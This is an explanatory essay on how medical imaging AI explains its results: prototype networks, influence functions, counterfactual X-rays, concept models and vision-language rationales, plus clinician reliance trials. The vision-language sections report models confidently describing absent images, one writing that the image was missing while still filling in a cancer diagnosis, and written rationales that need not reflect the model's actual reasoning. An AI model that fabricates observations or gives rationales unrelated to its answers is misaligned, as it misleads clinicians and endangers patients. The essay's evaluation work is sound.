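*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted this design to breast lumps on mammograms. Radiologists look closely at a lump's margin. A sharply defined margin suggests a harmless lump, while a spiculated one, with thin spikes radiating outwards, suggests cancer. IAIA-BL compares the image with 11 prototypes of three kinds of margin. For each prototype, it averages the match scores of the best-matching 5% of patches (9 of 196), because a margin extends over several patches.

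The network then calculates the chance of cancer from the three margin scores alone. A higher spiculated score raises it, and a higher score for either of the other margins lowers it. A radiologist can see which margin the network found, which earlier lumps it matched and how much the margin affected the result. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any lump with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so a score of 5% or 95% on its own would lead to the same decision. But a radiologist who could see that the network had misread the margin would have a reason to overrule it.

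Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of Barnett's co-authors, is the best-known advocate of such designs. She has argued since 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *IAIA-BL* repeats her argument that a post hoc explanation may not match what the model did, whereas an interpretable model's explanation is its own calculation. Doctors can spot faulty reasoning before acting on a result, and developers can remove a bad prototype. Afroogh and colleagues' objection to simpler models that imitate complex ones does not apply, because an interpretable model does not imitate another model.

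The argument is strongest if interpretability does not reduce accuracy. IAIA-BL had an AUROC of 0.951 for recognising margins, compared with 0.947 for a black-box network trained on the same data. Its AUROC for predicting cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted black box and 0.91 for Duke radiologists. Because the cancer comparison used only 75 test images, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the study cannot show whether interpretability reduced accuracy. The study also did not test whether radiologists read mammograms better with the system.

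When the team first applied ProtoPNet to mammograms, accuracy looked high, but the network was using parts of the image outside the lump. It had learned shortcuts, as a black box can, despite its interpretable design. The team then had a radiologist mark the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images and penalised the network for finding matches elsewhere. In the final model, 94% of the most strongly matching area lay on the lump, up from 51% for ProtoPNet, but only 41% lay on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked as relevant.

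Such a penalty can also remove real evidence. Tschandl and colleagues saw from heat maps that their network gave unusual weight to the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by sunlight that can turn into cancer. The skin around these patches is also sun-damaged. When medical students learned to look for this damage, they correctly identified 47.3% of the lesions, up from 32.5%. Penalizing the network for using skin outside the lesion would have trained it to ignore a useful sign.

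### Similar to the model, different to a doctor

A doctor can inspect a prototype network's calculation only from the feature vectors onwards. The layers that turn pixels into those vectors are as opaque as those in any other network. If two patches have nearly the same vector, the software can show them side by side and report a high similarity, but the doctor has to guess what they have in common.

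Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this guess can be very wrong. They argue that people can understand a prototype network's reasoning only if the network scores patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. They tested both halves of this condition on photographs of birds.

In one experiment, researchers chose a prototype of a bird's head that the network had correctly matched to the head in a new photograph. They then added noise to the photograph, too faint for a person to see. The network still named the right species, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score than before. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the faulty explanation.

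The other experiment is closer to what could happen in a hospital. Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks on photographs of 200 bird species, after heavily compressing the image files for half of the species. Compression leaves faint traces that people barely notice. When the team showed the networks uncompressed versions of the test photographs, the similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply, although the birds looked the same. The networks had been relying partly on the traces, but the display had shown only a matching part of a bird.

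A hospital that compresses one ward's scans more than another's could create the same problem. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images would have similar effects, but they did not test medical images. In the injured patient's case, if the stored patch of lung edge also contains part of a chest drain, the network may match the drain while the doctor sees two lung edges.

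*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, lists text markers, image edges and coloured skin patches among the features that prototypes have wrongly represented. The remedies it describes are using lesion outlines drawn by experts (as in IAIA-BL), switching off bad prototypes by hand, and getting feedback from clinicians. For retrieval, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* reports that using heat maps to guide the choice of features raised accuracy from 77% to 84%.

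Other remedies change the prototypes themselves. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits a prototype that mixes two visual concepts into two prototypes. This might separate a lung edge from a drain if someone noticed the mixture. *ProtoMask* (2025) ties each prototype to a region with a definite outline, because the usual displays spread over the image. Some of these regions cover much of the object, so a doctor would know exactly where the match was but not which feature in it mattered.

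*ProtoQuant* (2026) tests whether prototypes stay in place when they should. It uses a benchmark that measures how far matches move, where a lower score is better. InfoDisent, an older method, scored 0.37, and all the other methods, including ProtoQuant, scored much higher. The comparison did not use medical images.

*GRAPE* (2026) applies prototypes to chest X-rays and links each prototype to a medical concept in words. It can also warn a doctor who marks an area for one finding when the network's evidence there supports a different one. But the strongest point of its similarity maps fell inside the radiologists' boxes only 7% to 14% of the time, partly because the maps are only seven cells by seven. The link to words also made the prototypes for each concept almost identical, so a display of five matching cases might contain little more information than one. The researchers have tested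 the warning only on simulated disagreements, which they created by corrupting labels.

Rudin's argument still partly holds despite these results. A prototype display accurately shows that a particular match raised the score, and no heat map added afterwards can guarantee that accuracy. But to find out why the two patches matched, someone has to edit the image and run the model again.

### Finding the training cases that mattered

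The cases most similar to a patient's may not be the ones that did most to produce the result. *Influence functions* estimate how the model's output for this patient would change if one training case had been missing. Retraining a network once for every missing X-ray would take far too long, so the software estimates the effect from the finished model:

change in score ≈ (1/n) × (effect of the weights on this score) × (inverse curvature) × (pull of the training case on the weights)

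Here *n* is the number of training cases, and the *curvature* describes how strongly all the cases together constrain the weights. If the constraint is weak, removing one case changes the weights more.

The simplest model has a single weight and gives every patient the average of its training labels. With ten training cases, eight positive, it gives everyone a score of 0.80. The formula estimates that removing one positive case would change the score by (0.80 − 1)/10, or −0.020. The true change is from 8/10 to 7/9, or −0.022. The estimate can be much worse in a large network, because the formula assumes that training has settled on one best set of weights and that removing a case barely changes them. Engineers should therefore check an important finding by retraining without the cases in question.

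A training case can strongly affect the model's score without resembling the patient's image, for example if it was mislabelled and shifted the model's weights in an unusual way. If the X-rays that most raised the injured patient's score nearly all showed chest drains, the manufacturer would know which images to correct or replace. The finding would also help explain how the model came to rely on drains. But it would give the doctor no direct evidence of air around this patient's lung, and few doctors could request the analysis because it requires the training data.

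### Redrawing the patient's image

A *counterfactual image* is a version of the patient's image altered to change the model's result. For the injured patient, the software might produce an X-ray that looks almost the same but scores 0.10. The difference between the two images suggests what the model responded to, such as texture or brightness, while a heat map shows only the location.

*Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* gives the usual requirements that the changes be small and local and that the new image look real. Most methods therefore use an image generator, a second network that has learned what such images look like.

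Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, built a system that makes counterfactual images for a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. One generator redraws healthy lungs as diseased, and another does the reverse. During training, other networks are trained to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones, which leads the generators to make more realistic images. An X-ray that passes through both generators must also end up nearly unchanged, which discourages unnecessary alterations. The team also penalised the generators whenever a redrawn image did not change the pneumonia model's answer.

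With that last penalty, 94.68% of the redrawn images changed the model's result, compared with 37.75% for generators trained without it. Those generators had learned how healthy and diseased X-rays differ in general, so a doctor who took their alterations for explanations would usually have been looking at differences that did not decide the model's result.

The penalty reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A generator still has to make the image resemble the other group, so it may alter anything that distinguishes the two groups, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose it erases both the lung's edge and the drain from the injured patient's X-ray, and the score falls from 0.83 to 0.05. Together, the two changes were enough to lower the score, but the picture can't show whether both were necessary. To find out, an engineer would have to change one feature at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues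 did when they swapped only the side markers.

Mertes and colleagues tested their images on 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person saw 12 X-rays with either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map, and tried to predict whether the AI had answered "pneumonia". The AI was wrong about half of the 12. People with counterfactual images predicted its answers much better than either heat map group and were more satisfied with the explanations. People who saw LIME maps, one of the two kinds of heat map, trusted the AI about as much as people with counterfactual images did, although they predicted its answers less well.

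The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a counterfactual image always moves towards the answer the AI did not give. If the lungs became clearer as a participant moved the slider, the participant could infer that the AI had answered "pneumonia" without knowing much else about the model. The heat maps did not reveal the answer in this way, because the team had left out evidence against it.

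The study also measured how well people predicted the AI's decisions, not whether they could tell when it was wrong about the patient. Radiologists might react differently to the images. Mertes and colleagues made the changes strong enough for laypeople to notice, and they expect experts to find them exaggerated. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, also describes it as difficult to produce counterfactual images that are both realistic and clinically relevant.

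A counterfactual image gives the doctor a hypothesis about the model. It doesn't show what the patient's chest would look like without the disease, or confirm that the disease is present.

### How doctors use precedents

Doctors reason from earlier cases too. Spada and colleagues describe radiologists who consult textbooks, websites and colleagues, or search the hospital's archive, when a scan puzzles them. What they find doesn't prove the diagnosis either, and the cases they remember are a biased sample. A cancer specialist has seen far more malignant lumps than a family doctor has, so she needs the same correction as the dermatologist with seven malignant cases out of ten.

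A doctor can explain in what respect two cases are alike, whereas a similarity score of 0.96 doesn't identify a shared feature that anyone could check or dispute. A radiologist might recall an X-ray with a line that looked like the edge of a collapsed lung but was a fold of skin. She could tell because the line continued beyond the ribs, which a lung's edge can't do. She can check whether the line on the injured patient's X-ray also continues beyond the ribs, and a colleague can object that the earlier patient was lying down and this one was standing.

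Retrieved cases are useful when they prompt the doctor to compare possible explanations. If an archive shows her one confirmed pneumothorax and one confirmed skin fold, both similar to the patient's X-ray, she has two explanations to test. She has to follow the line on the patient's X-ray to choose between them, and if she still can't tell, an ultrasound or CT scan can settle the question. The retrieved cases must have confirmed diagnoses, as Spada and colleagues insist. A skin fold misfiled as a pneumothorax would lead her to repeat the mistake.

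## Weighing reasons the AI gives in words

With a heat map or a row of similar cases, the doctor has to work out which feature mattered, but an AI that gives its reasons in words can name it. For example, it might display this beside the injured patient's X-ray: "The edge of the left lung is visible, with no lung markings beyond it." The doctor can look for both signs, and a colleague can disagree about them.

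Two kinds of software give reasons in words. A *concept model* scores a fixed list of medical findings and calculates its diagnosis from those scores. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text, so it can also write out reasons for its answer, called a *written rationale*. Unlike a concept model's scores, a written rationale may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

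### Findings first, diagnosis second

Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, built a concept model using 8,854 images from 994 women. The network locates a lump and scores five properties from BI-RADS, the grading system for breast images: the lump's shape, orientation and margin, the brightness of its interior, and the appearance of the tissue behind it. It then calculates a cancer score from those five numbers. The simplest version uses one weight for each number.

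A similar model for pneumothorax might use two findings:

*z* = −3 + 3 × (lung edge visible) + 2.5 × (no markings beyond it)

Suppose the network scores the first finding 0.90 and the second 0.76. Then *z* is −3 + 2.7 + 1.9 = 1.6, which again gives a score of 0.83. The doctor follows the line on the X-ray, sees that it continues beyond the ribs and recognises it as a fold of skin. She changes the first finding to 0, and the software recalculates *z* as −1.1 and the score as 0.25. She now knows how much the score depended on the finding she rejected.

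Bunnell and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's wrong findings with a radiologist's. When they moved each wrong score just across the halfway mark, the simplest model's AUROC for cancer rose from 0.863 to 0.885. When they moved the scores almost all the way, to 99% certainty, it fell to 0.839. They suspect that the model's last step couldn't handle such certain scores because it had learned from less certain ones. The confidence intervals overlap, but the result suggests that products that let a doctor tick "present" or "absent" could make the diagnosis worse even when the doctor's corrections are right.

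The AI's accuracy also varies by finding. The AUROC was 0.92 for the margin but only 0.62 for the tissue behind the lump, which was also the property two radiologists agreed on least. A doctor should trust a statement about the margin more than one about the tissue behind the lump, even though the two look alike on the screen.

### What else a finding's score can carry

A score of 0.90 for "lung edge visible" can contain information about something other than the lung edge, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose engineers train the whole network at once to get both the findings and the diagnosis right. Because drains help to predict a pneumothorax, the network may learn to score a visible lung edge 0.90 when there is a drain and 0.70 when there isn't. Both scores count as "present", so the finding still matches the radiologist's label. But the extra 0.20 raises the final score from 0.73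 to 0.83, and the doctor can't see that the drain caused the increase.

Bunnell and colleagues trained their model in stages and froze each stage before starting the next, so the cancer labels couldn't change the finding scores. Training therefore didn't reward hiding extra information about cancer in those scores, though graded scores may still carry some by accident. The researchers also tried a version with one extra number that had no medical name. Without corrections, its AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the other versions', and small corrections to the findings didn't change it. This suggests that the network relied on the unnamed number and made little use of the findings, so a doctor reading the five named properties would have learned little about that model's score.

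How a model responds to corrections is therefore a useful test, but developers can misread it. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, split the effect of corrections into two parts:

average error after correction = average error before + harm − useful gain

Corrections can improve a model's prediction, but even a true correction can make it worse, because two mistakes may cancel each other out. Suppose a cancer is oval with a spiky margin, and the model has called it irregular with a smooth margin. If a radiologist corrects only the shape, the cancer score falls, because the irregular shape was the only feature keeping it up.

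Lai and colleagues tested a training method on three collections of breast ultrasound images and found that it made such harm rarer. But in all 21 comparisons with ordinary training on corrections, it reduced the benefit of corrections by more than it reduced the harm. A hospital should ask a manufacturer for figures on both benefit and harm, because a model that ignored every correction would do no harm.

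### IBUS and the reader's own words

*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBUS, a system that combines the image with BI-RADS findings entered by the radiologist, rather than predicting them itself. Because the network also uses the image, its result can depend on things in the image other than these findings. Its AUROC was 0.824 across 14 outside datasets with 6,741 patients. Retraining it without descriptions of the margin lowered the AUROC to 0.781, the largest drop from removing any type of finding.

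In one malignant case, deleting the word "indistinct" from the description of the margin lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 74 percentage points. If a radiologist enters "indistinct" because the margin worries her, and the probability then rises, part of the rise reflects her own opinion. She can't count that part as a second opinion, but she can measure it by changing the word and running IBUS again.

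Zhong and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. Eight radiologists revised the descriptions they thought inaccurate, and the team reran IBUS with each radiologist's version. Performance rose with some versions and fell with others, but most of the changes were not statistically significant. The team takes this as a sign that IBUS tolerates differences between readers. But average performance can also stay level when large changes in individual patients cancel out, and the "indistinct" case shows that such changes occur.

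The same eight radiologists took part in a reader study of 300 cases, about half of them cancers. They first diagnosed every case alone. More than two weeks later, they described each lesion in BI-RADS terms, then diagnosed it again after seeing the cancer probability, three suggested BI-RADS grades and a heat map.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 67.9% | 83.0% |
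| Radiologists with IBUS | 74.0% | 83.6% |
| IBUS alone | 84.6% | 70.8% |

The radiologists found more cancers with IBUS, but the study can't show that IBUS's explanations were the reason. The assisted reading always came second, and having to describe each lesion systematically may have helped by itself. Nobody saw the probability without the heat map. Even with IBUS, the radiologists missed 26% of the cancers, compared with 15% for IBUS alone, so they must have overruled it in some cases where it was right.

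In one of these cases, shown in the paper's appendix, IBUS correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven of the eight radiologists thought the heat map highlighted the wrong region. Seven kept their wrong diagnosis of benign, and one senior radiologist changed theirs. In another case, IBUS wrongly classified a cancer as benign, and all eight thought the heat map highlighted a relevant region, but most kept their diagnosis of malignant. Anyone who judged IBUS by how sensible its heat map looked would have been wrong in both cases.

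Zhong and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. The paper is also inconsistent about when radiologists changed their minds. In the main text, the team writes that radiologists revised a grade only when they thought the heat map highlighted a relevant region, which the team sees as a possible safeguard. But in one case described in an appendix caption, all four junior radiologists correctly changed their diagnosis from benign to malignant even though everyone thought the heat map was wrong. A rule of ignoring results with odd heat maps would have prevented that correction.

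### How a model learns to write reasons

A vision-language model turns the image into lists of numbers and processes them together with the words of the request. It then picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. If the rationale comes before the answer, the answer can depend on it. The answer can also depend directly on the image or on the patient's history in the request, even if the rationale doesn't mention them.

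*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model was trained at the chip maker NVIDIA. Radiologists recorded themselves thinking aloud while reading 100 X-rays. A language model then rewrote about 100,000 hospital reports in the same style, and the X-ray model learned to imitate the results. A second stage of training favoured outputs whose list of abnormalities matched the labels.

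One of the published examples starts from a short report of a chest tube, a small pneumothorax, some fluid, an enlarged heart and a clear left lung. In the rewritten version, a narrator also inspects the windpipe, collarbones and ribs and finds them normal. The report mentions none of these, and the language model that added them had only the report as input, so the X-ray model was learning to describe observations that nobody had recorded. The second stage had no correct reasoning to compare the model's reasoning with, so a model could get credit for naming the right abnormalities even if its steps were faulty.

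The 2025 paper nevertheless presents the written reasoning as revealing "why a conclusion was reached". The same group is more careful in a later paper on CT scans. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that an explanation's plausibility doesn't by itself establish that it faithfully represents the model's internal computation. Philosophers had already drawn this distinction between rationales and actual reasons.

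A written rationale explains a diagnosis only if the image influences the rationale and the rationale influences the diagnosis. Researchers have tested both influences separately.

### Diagnoses without an image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested the first link by writing 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sending them to AI models without the images. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than normal results, and its common answers included melanoma and heart attacks.

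The team also gave four models six standard tests of image understanding without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from ordinary guessing. On one medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 65.5% with them. Random guessing would get 20%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over chance. Some questions also include a case history, which a good doctor could use to guess the answer without the image.

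In one experiment, the team trained a small text-only language model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, after removing the images. On new questions from the benchmark, the model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. It had learned patterns in the questions and answer options that the radiologists had no chance to learn, so the comparison did not measure skill at reading X-rays. But the result shows that neither a high score nor a convincing description proves that a model used the image.

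Asadi and colleagues say that a reader can't tell from a model's text whether it used the image, though they don't claim that models ignore images when they have them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point and therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing.

Later models vary widely. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) gave three of them prompts that asked for a diagnosis and said an image was attached when none was, running each prompt 100 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always declined to give a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for every combination of age, sex and race that Vohra tried. For a 32-year-old white man asking about his chest X-ray, it diagnosed a pneumothorax in 54 of 100 replies. For a Black man of the same age, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease more common in Black Americans, in 77.

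When Vohra tested Claude Opus 4.7 with the image missing, it declined to give a diagnosis if the prompt didn't describe the patient. When the prompt came from a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. Vohra then changed "mole" to "lesion", and it declined every time. In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, it wrote that the image was missing but still filled in the separate diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would have recorded a suspected cancer.

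In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on medical and other questions, some paired with a blank image or one from a different question. The table shows how often three of the newer models accepted such an image. A model accepted the image under the ordinary prompt if it answered without expressing uncertainty, and under the other prompt if it classified the image as related to the question.

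| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that first asks whether the image fits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

Asking the model to check the image first is clearly worthwhile. The figures in the middle column probably overstate the problem, though, because a question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" makes sense for any chest X-ray. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the failures that remained after special training were mostly in cases where the right and wrong images look alike. If a hospital sends the model the wrong patient's chest X-ray, the model may be unable to detect the mistake, so the hospital has to catch it by checking the patient's identity.

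### Changing one detail in the reasoning

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested the second link, from rationale to answer, in two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Each model wrote reasons for its answers to questions about medical scans. Another language model changed one clinical detail in those reasons, such as turning an enlarged heart into a normal one, and worked out which answer would then follow. The researchers inserted the edited reasons as if the medical model had just written them and let it complete the answer.

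Among the cases where the edit should have changed the answer, the answer followed it in 73.5% for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the reasons without changing any clinical fact altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, so the content of the text clearly mattered. The results also depended on the type of detail:

| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med followed the edit | MedGemma followed the edit |
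|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Location | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| Density | 47.1% | 38.5% |
| Left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

LLaVA-Med followed left-right edits less often than any other kind of edit. When the researchers instead presented the edited text as outside evidence, both models followed left-right edits least often, LLaVA-Med in 3.4% of 29 cases and MedGemma in 26.3% of 38. These samples are small, but the weakness is worrying because a chest drain on the wrong side can injure a healthy lung. A doctor who reads "left pneumothorax" in a rationale shouldn't assume that the model used the side it named.

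A high rate of following the edits is only partly good, because a model that followed a false edit was relying on the text over the unchanged image. MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6% when the edits were presented as evidence. The experiment also shows only that the reasons can change the answer. When nobody has edited them, the model might have given the same answer without writing any reasons.

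Text supplied with the image can have a similar effect. Bhowal and colleagues summarise earlier work by Moll and colleagues, who planted cues in the input to a chest X-ray model, such as a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned them. Text cues shifted the explanations more than image cues did, and explanation quality was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. If a doctor writes "suspected left pneumothorax" on the request, a rationale that agrees with her may partly be repeating her suspicion.

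### Checks a department can run

A radiology department can test a vision-language model on past cases without access to its internals. The test should use the same software version and request format as daily work.

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the image | Send the usual request with a blank image, then with none | The model describes findings or names a diagnosis |
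| Swap left and right | Mirror the X-ray and replace the side marker to match | The rationale still names the original side |
| Remove the clinical history | Send the image without the patient's age, symptoms or suspected diagnosis | Findings that should be visible on the image appear or disappear |
| Verify each finding | Have a radiologist read the X-ray first, then look for every finding in the rationale | The radiologist can't see findings that the rationale describes |

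For the first check, the request shouldn't mention that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was missing and asked the model to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, so it was evidently behaving differently. The department should vary the wording, as Vohra did with "mole" and "lesion", and read the diagnosis field as well as the text. It also needs enough trials, because even if the model declines all 30 requests without an image, the 95% Wilson interval for how often it invents a diagnosis still extends to about 11%.

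Mirroring an X-ray also moves the heart to the other side, which is rare in real patients and may confuse the model. A second test is to keep the image the same and change "left-sided pain" to "right-sided pain" in the request. The model should still report a visible lung edge on the same side.

A model may reasonably use the patient's history to judge how likely a disease is, but whether a line is present on an X-ray doesn't depend on the patient's symptoms. If the model's input included the injury and the breathlessness, a doctor who combines its answer with the 30% prior may count them twice.

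The last check takes the most work because a rationale can be a page long. The radiologist should record false statements even when the diagnosis is right, since an accuracy figure doesn't include them. Counting how often the diagnosis is wrong when a stated finding is false is also worthwhile, because doctors need that count to know how much a false finding should lower their confidence in the result.

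### When a stated finding justifies the diagnosis

Suppose the rationale for the injured patient mentions a line marking the edge of the left lung, and the doctor looks and finds it, with no lung markings beyond it. She then has a good reason to diagnose a pneumothorax, even if the model based its answer on a chest drain or on the word "breathless" in the request. Similarly, a medical student who had overheard the diagnosis might point to the same line and pretend to have spotted it himself. The line would still be evidence of a pneumothorax, even though his account of how he knew was false.

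The justification comes from the sign and from what medicine knows about it. The doctor used the rationale only to find where to look, so she has to be able to check the finding herself. If a model's stated reason for a cancer diagnosis is a "subtle texture" that no radiologist can see, that reason gives her no evidence beyond the model's accuracy record.

The finding also has to favour this diagnosis over the alternatives. A rationale may correctly state that the windpipe is central and the ribs are intact, but many patients without a pneumothorax have those features too. Many such statements can make a diagnosis look well supported when it depends entirely on one other finding. A rationale may also leave out signs against the diagnosis, such as a line that continues beyond the ribs, so the doctor has to look for those herself.

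Reading about a line in the AI's rationale makes it easier for the doctor to see one on the X-ray. She can guard against this by reading the X-ray first, or by asking a colleague who hasn't read the rationale. A fold of skin could still have misled both the model and the doctor, as with a flag from the AI. A randomised trial with 101 radiologists has tested how written explanations affect their diagnoses.

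If the stated finding turns out to be false, the doctor loses that reason for the diagnosis. But she shouldn't conclude that the patient is healthy, because the model may have been right for a reason it didn't state. IBUS was right in this way about the cancer that seven radiologists called benign.

For the patient whose lung has expanded again, the model might write that the edge of the left lung is visible. The doctor follows the lung markings to the chest wall and finds no edge. She can therefore reject the finding, even though she can't tell whether the drain led the model to write it.

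## How explanations change clinicians' diagnoses

A doctor who reads the explanation "the edge of the left lung is visible" might look for the edge and not find it, which is a good use of the explanation. Another doctor might be convinced without checking and insert a chest drain. Only experiments with clinicians can show which reaction is more common. The tests of heat maps at NIH, Stanford and Hanoi didn't have clinicians read the images, and the radiologists who used IBUS always saw its heat map together with its probability, so their results can't show the effect of the heat map alone.

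### What a fair trial compares

A trial of an explanation should compare clinicians who see only the AI's answer with clinicians who see the same answer plus the explanation. Many trials instead compare explained AI with no AI, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read in the standard way or with AI support. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. This is strong evidence for the AI, but it doesn't show whether any explanation contributed.

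The trial also needs cases in which the AI is wrong. Following wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting right advice is *underreliance*. An explanation that makes doctors agree with the AI more often will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance, so a trial with only right advice would show only the benefit. Researchers can plant mistakes one at a time. They can also use a deliberately biased model, as Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did with 457 clinicians in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. A biased model's mistakes follow a pattern, like those of a model that has learned a shortcut.

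Researchers should then report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, because the overall figure depends on how often the AI is right:

overall accuracy = (share of right advice × accuracy with right advice) + (share of wrong advice × accuracy with wrong advice)

Suppose an explanation has the following effect on a group of doctors.

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
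| Accuracy with right advice | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 50% | 35% |
| Overall, if the AI is right in 80% of cases | 82% | 83% |
| Overall, if the AI is right in 60% of cases | 74% | 71% |

A trial that used the better AI and reported only overall accuracy would show a small benefit from this explanation, even though the doctors caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. The explanation improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right in more than 75% of cases. At a hospital where the AI was right less often than that, showing the explanation would lower accuracy.

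Trials often include too few wrong AI answers to give a clear result. Researchers would need about 170 readings with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 50% to 35%, and more if each doctor contributes several readings.

A trial of AI explanations has to measure what clinicians decide as well as what they think of the AI. For example, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, separately measures trust, reliance and performance among clinicians estimating the age of a fetus from images.

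### Wrong advice without an explanation

Wrong AI advice does harm on its own. Sánchez reviewed several smaller or non-randomised studies. In one, an experiment on mammography, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. An explanation would be valuable if it reduced this effect.

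The evidence that heat maps help clinicians reject wrong AI suggestions is poor. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. This may be partly because doctors who don't yet suspect a mistake have no particular reason to look for one in the explanation. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

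### Boxes and comparison images

In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, took part in an online experiment with a simulated AI assistant called ChestAId. Most of the physicians were still in training. Radiologists had written the assistant's advice and prepared its explanations, which let the researchers decide when it would be wrong.

Each physician read eight chest X-rays and saw ChestAId's diagnosis after opening each one. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one kind of explanation, either a box around the important part of the X-ray or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's. The table gives the physicians' accuracy.

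| | Box | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Only the difference with right advice is statistically clear. There were 429 readings with wrong advice in total, too few to reliably detect a real difference of less than about 12 points. If both measured differences are accurate, boxes would be the better choice for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time.

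Wrong advice made physicians much less accurate with either explanation. Two of the eight patients had a pneumothorax. When ChestAId correctly identified it, physicians made the right diagnosis in 297 of 313 readings (95%). When it suggested pneumonia for the same X-rays, they were right in 26 of 115 (23%). Some physicians might have missed the pneumothorax without any AI, but they received right or wrong advice at random, so the advice must account for nearly all of the gap.

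The experiment shows that boxes worked better than comparison images when the advice was right. It doesn't show whether either worked better than no explanation, because ChestAId's diagnosis always came with one. The comparison images may even have discouraged some physicians from following the advice. For one patient with a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, 97% of physicians made the right diagnosis when correct advice came with a box, and 80% when it came with a comparison image.

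The researchers also measured "reliance without verification", which they call *simple trust*. They divided how closely a physician's final diagnosis matched the advice by the number of seconds the physician spent considering it. Someone who agreed fully after 10 seconds would score twice as high as someone who agreed fully after 20, and quick disagreement would give a negative score. Boxes produced higher scores than comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong.

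This measure doesn't distinguish answers that physicians didn't check from answers that were quick to check. A box marks one spot to look at, while a comparison image requires looking back and forth between two whole X-rays. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and about 23 on advice with a comparison image, and they may have saved those four seconds on searching rather than thinking. But agreeing faster with wrong advice is a bad sign either way, because whatever checking the physicians did had failed.

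### Underreliance on brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a randomised trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that puts more weight on the opposite mistake. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on head CT scans. Each worked without AI, with only the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time.

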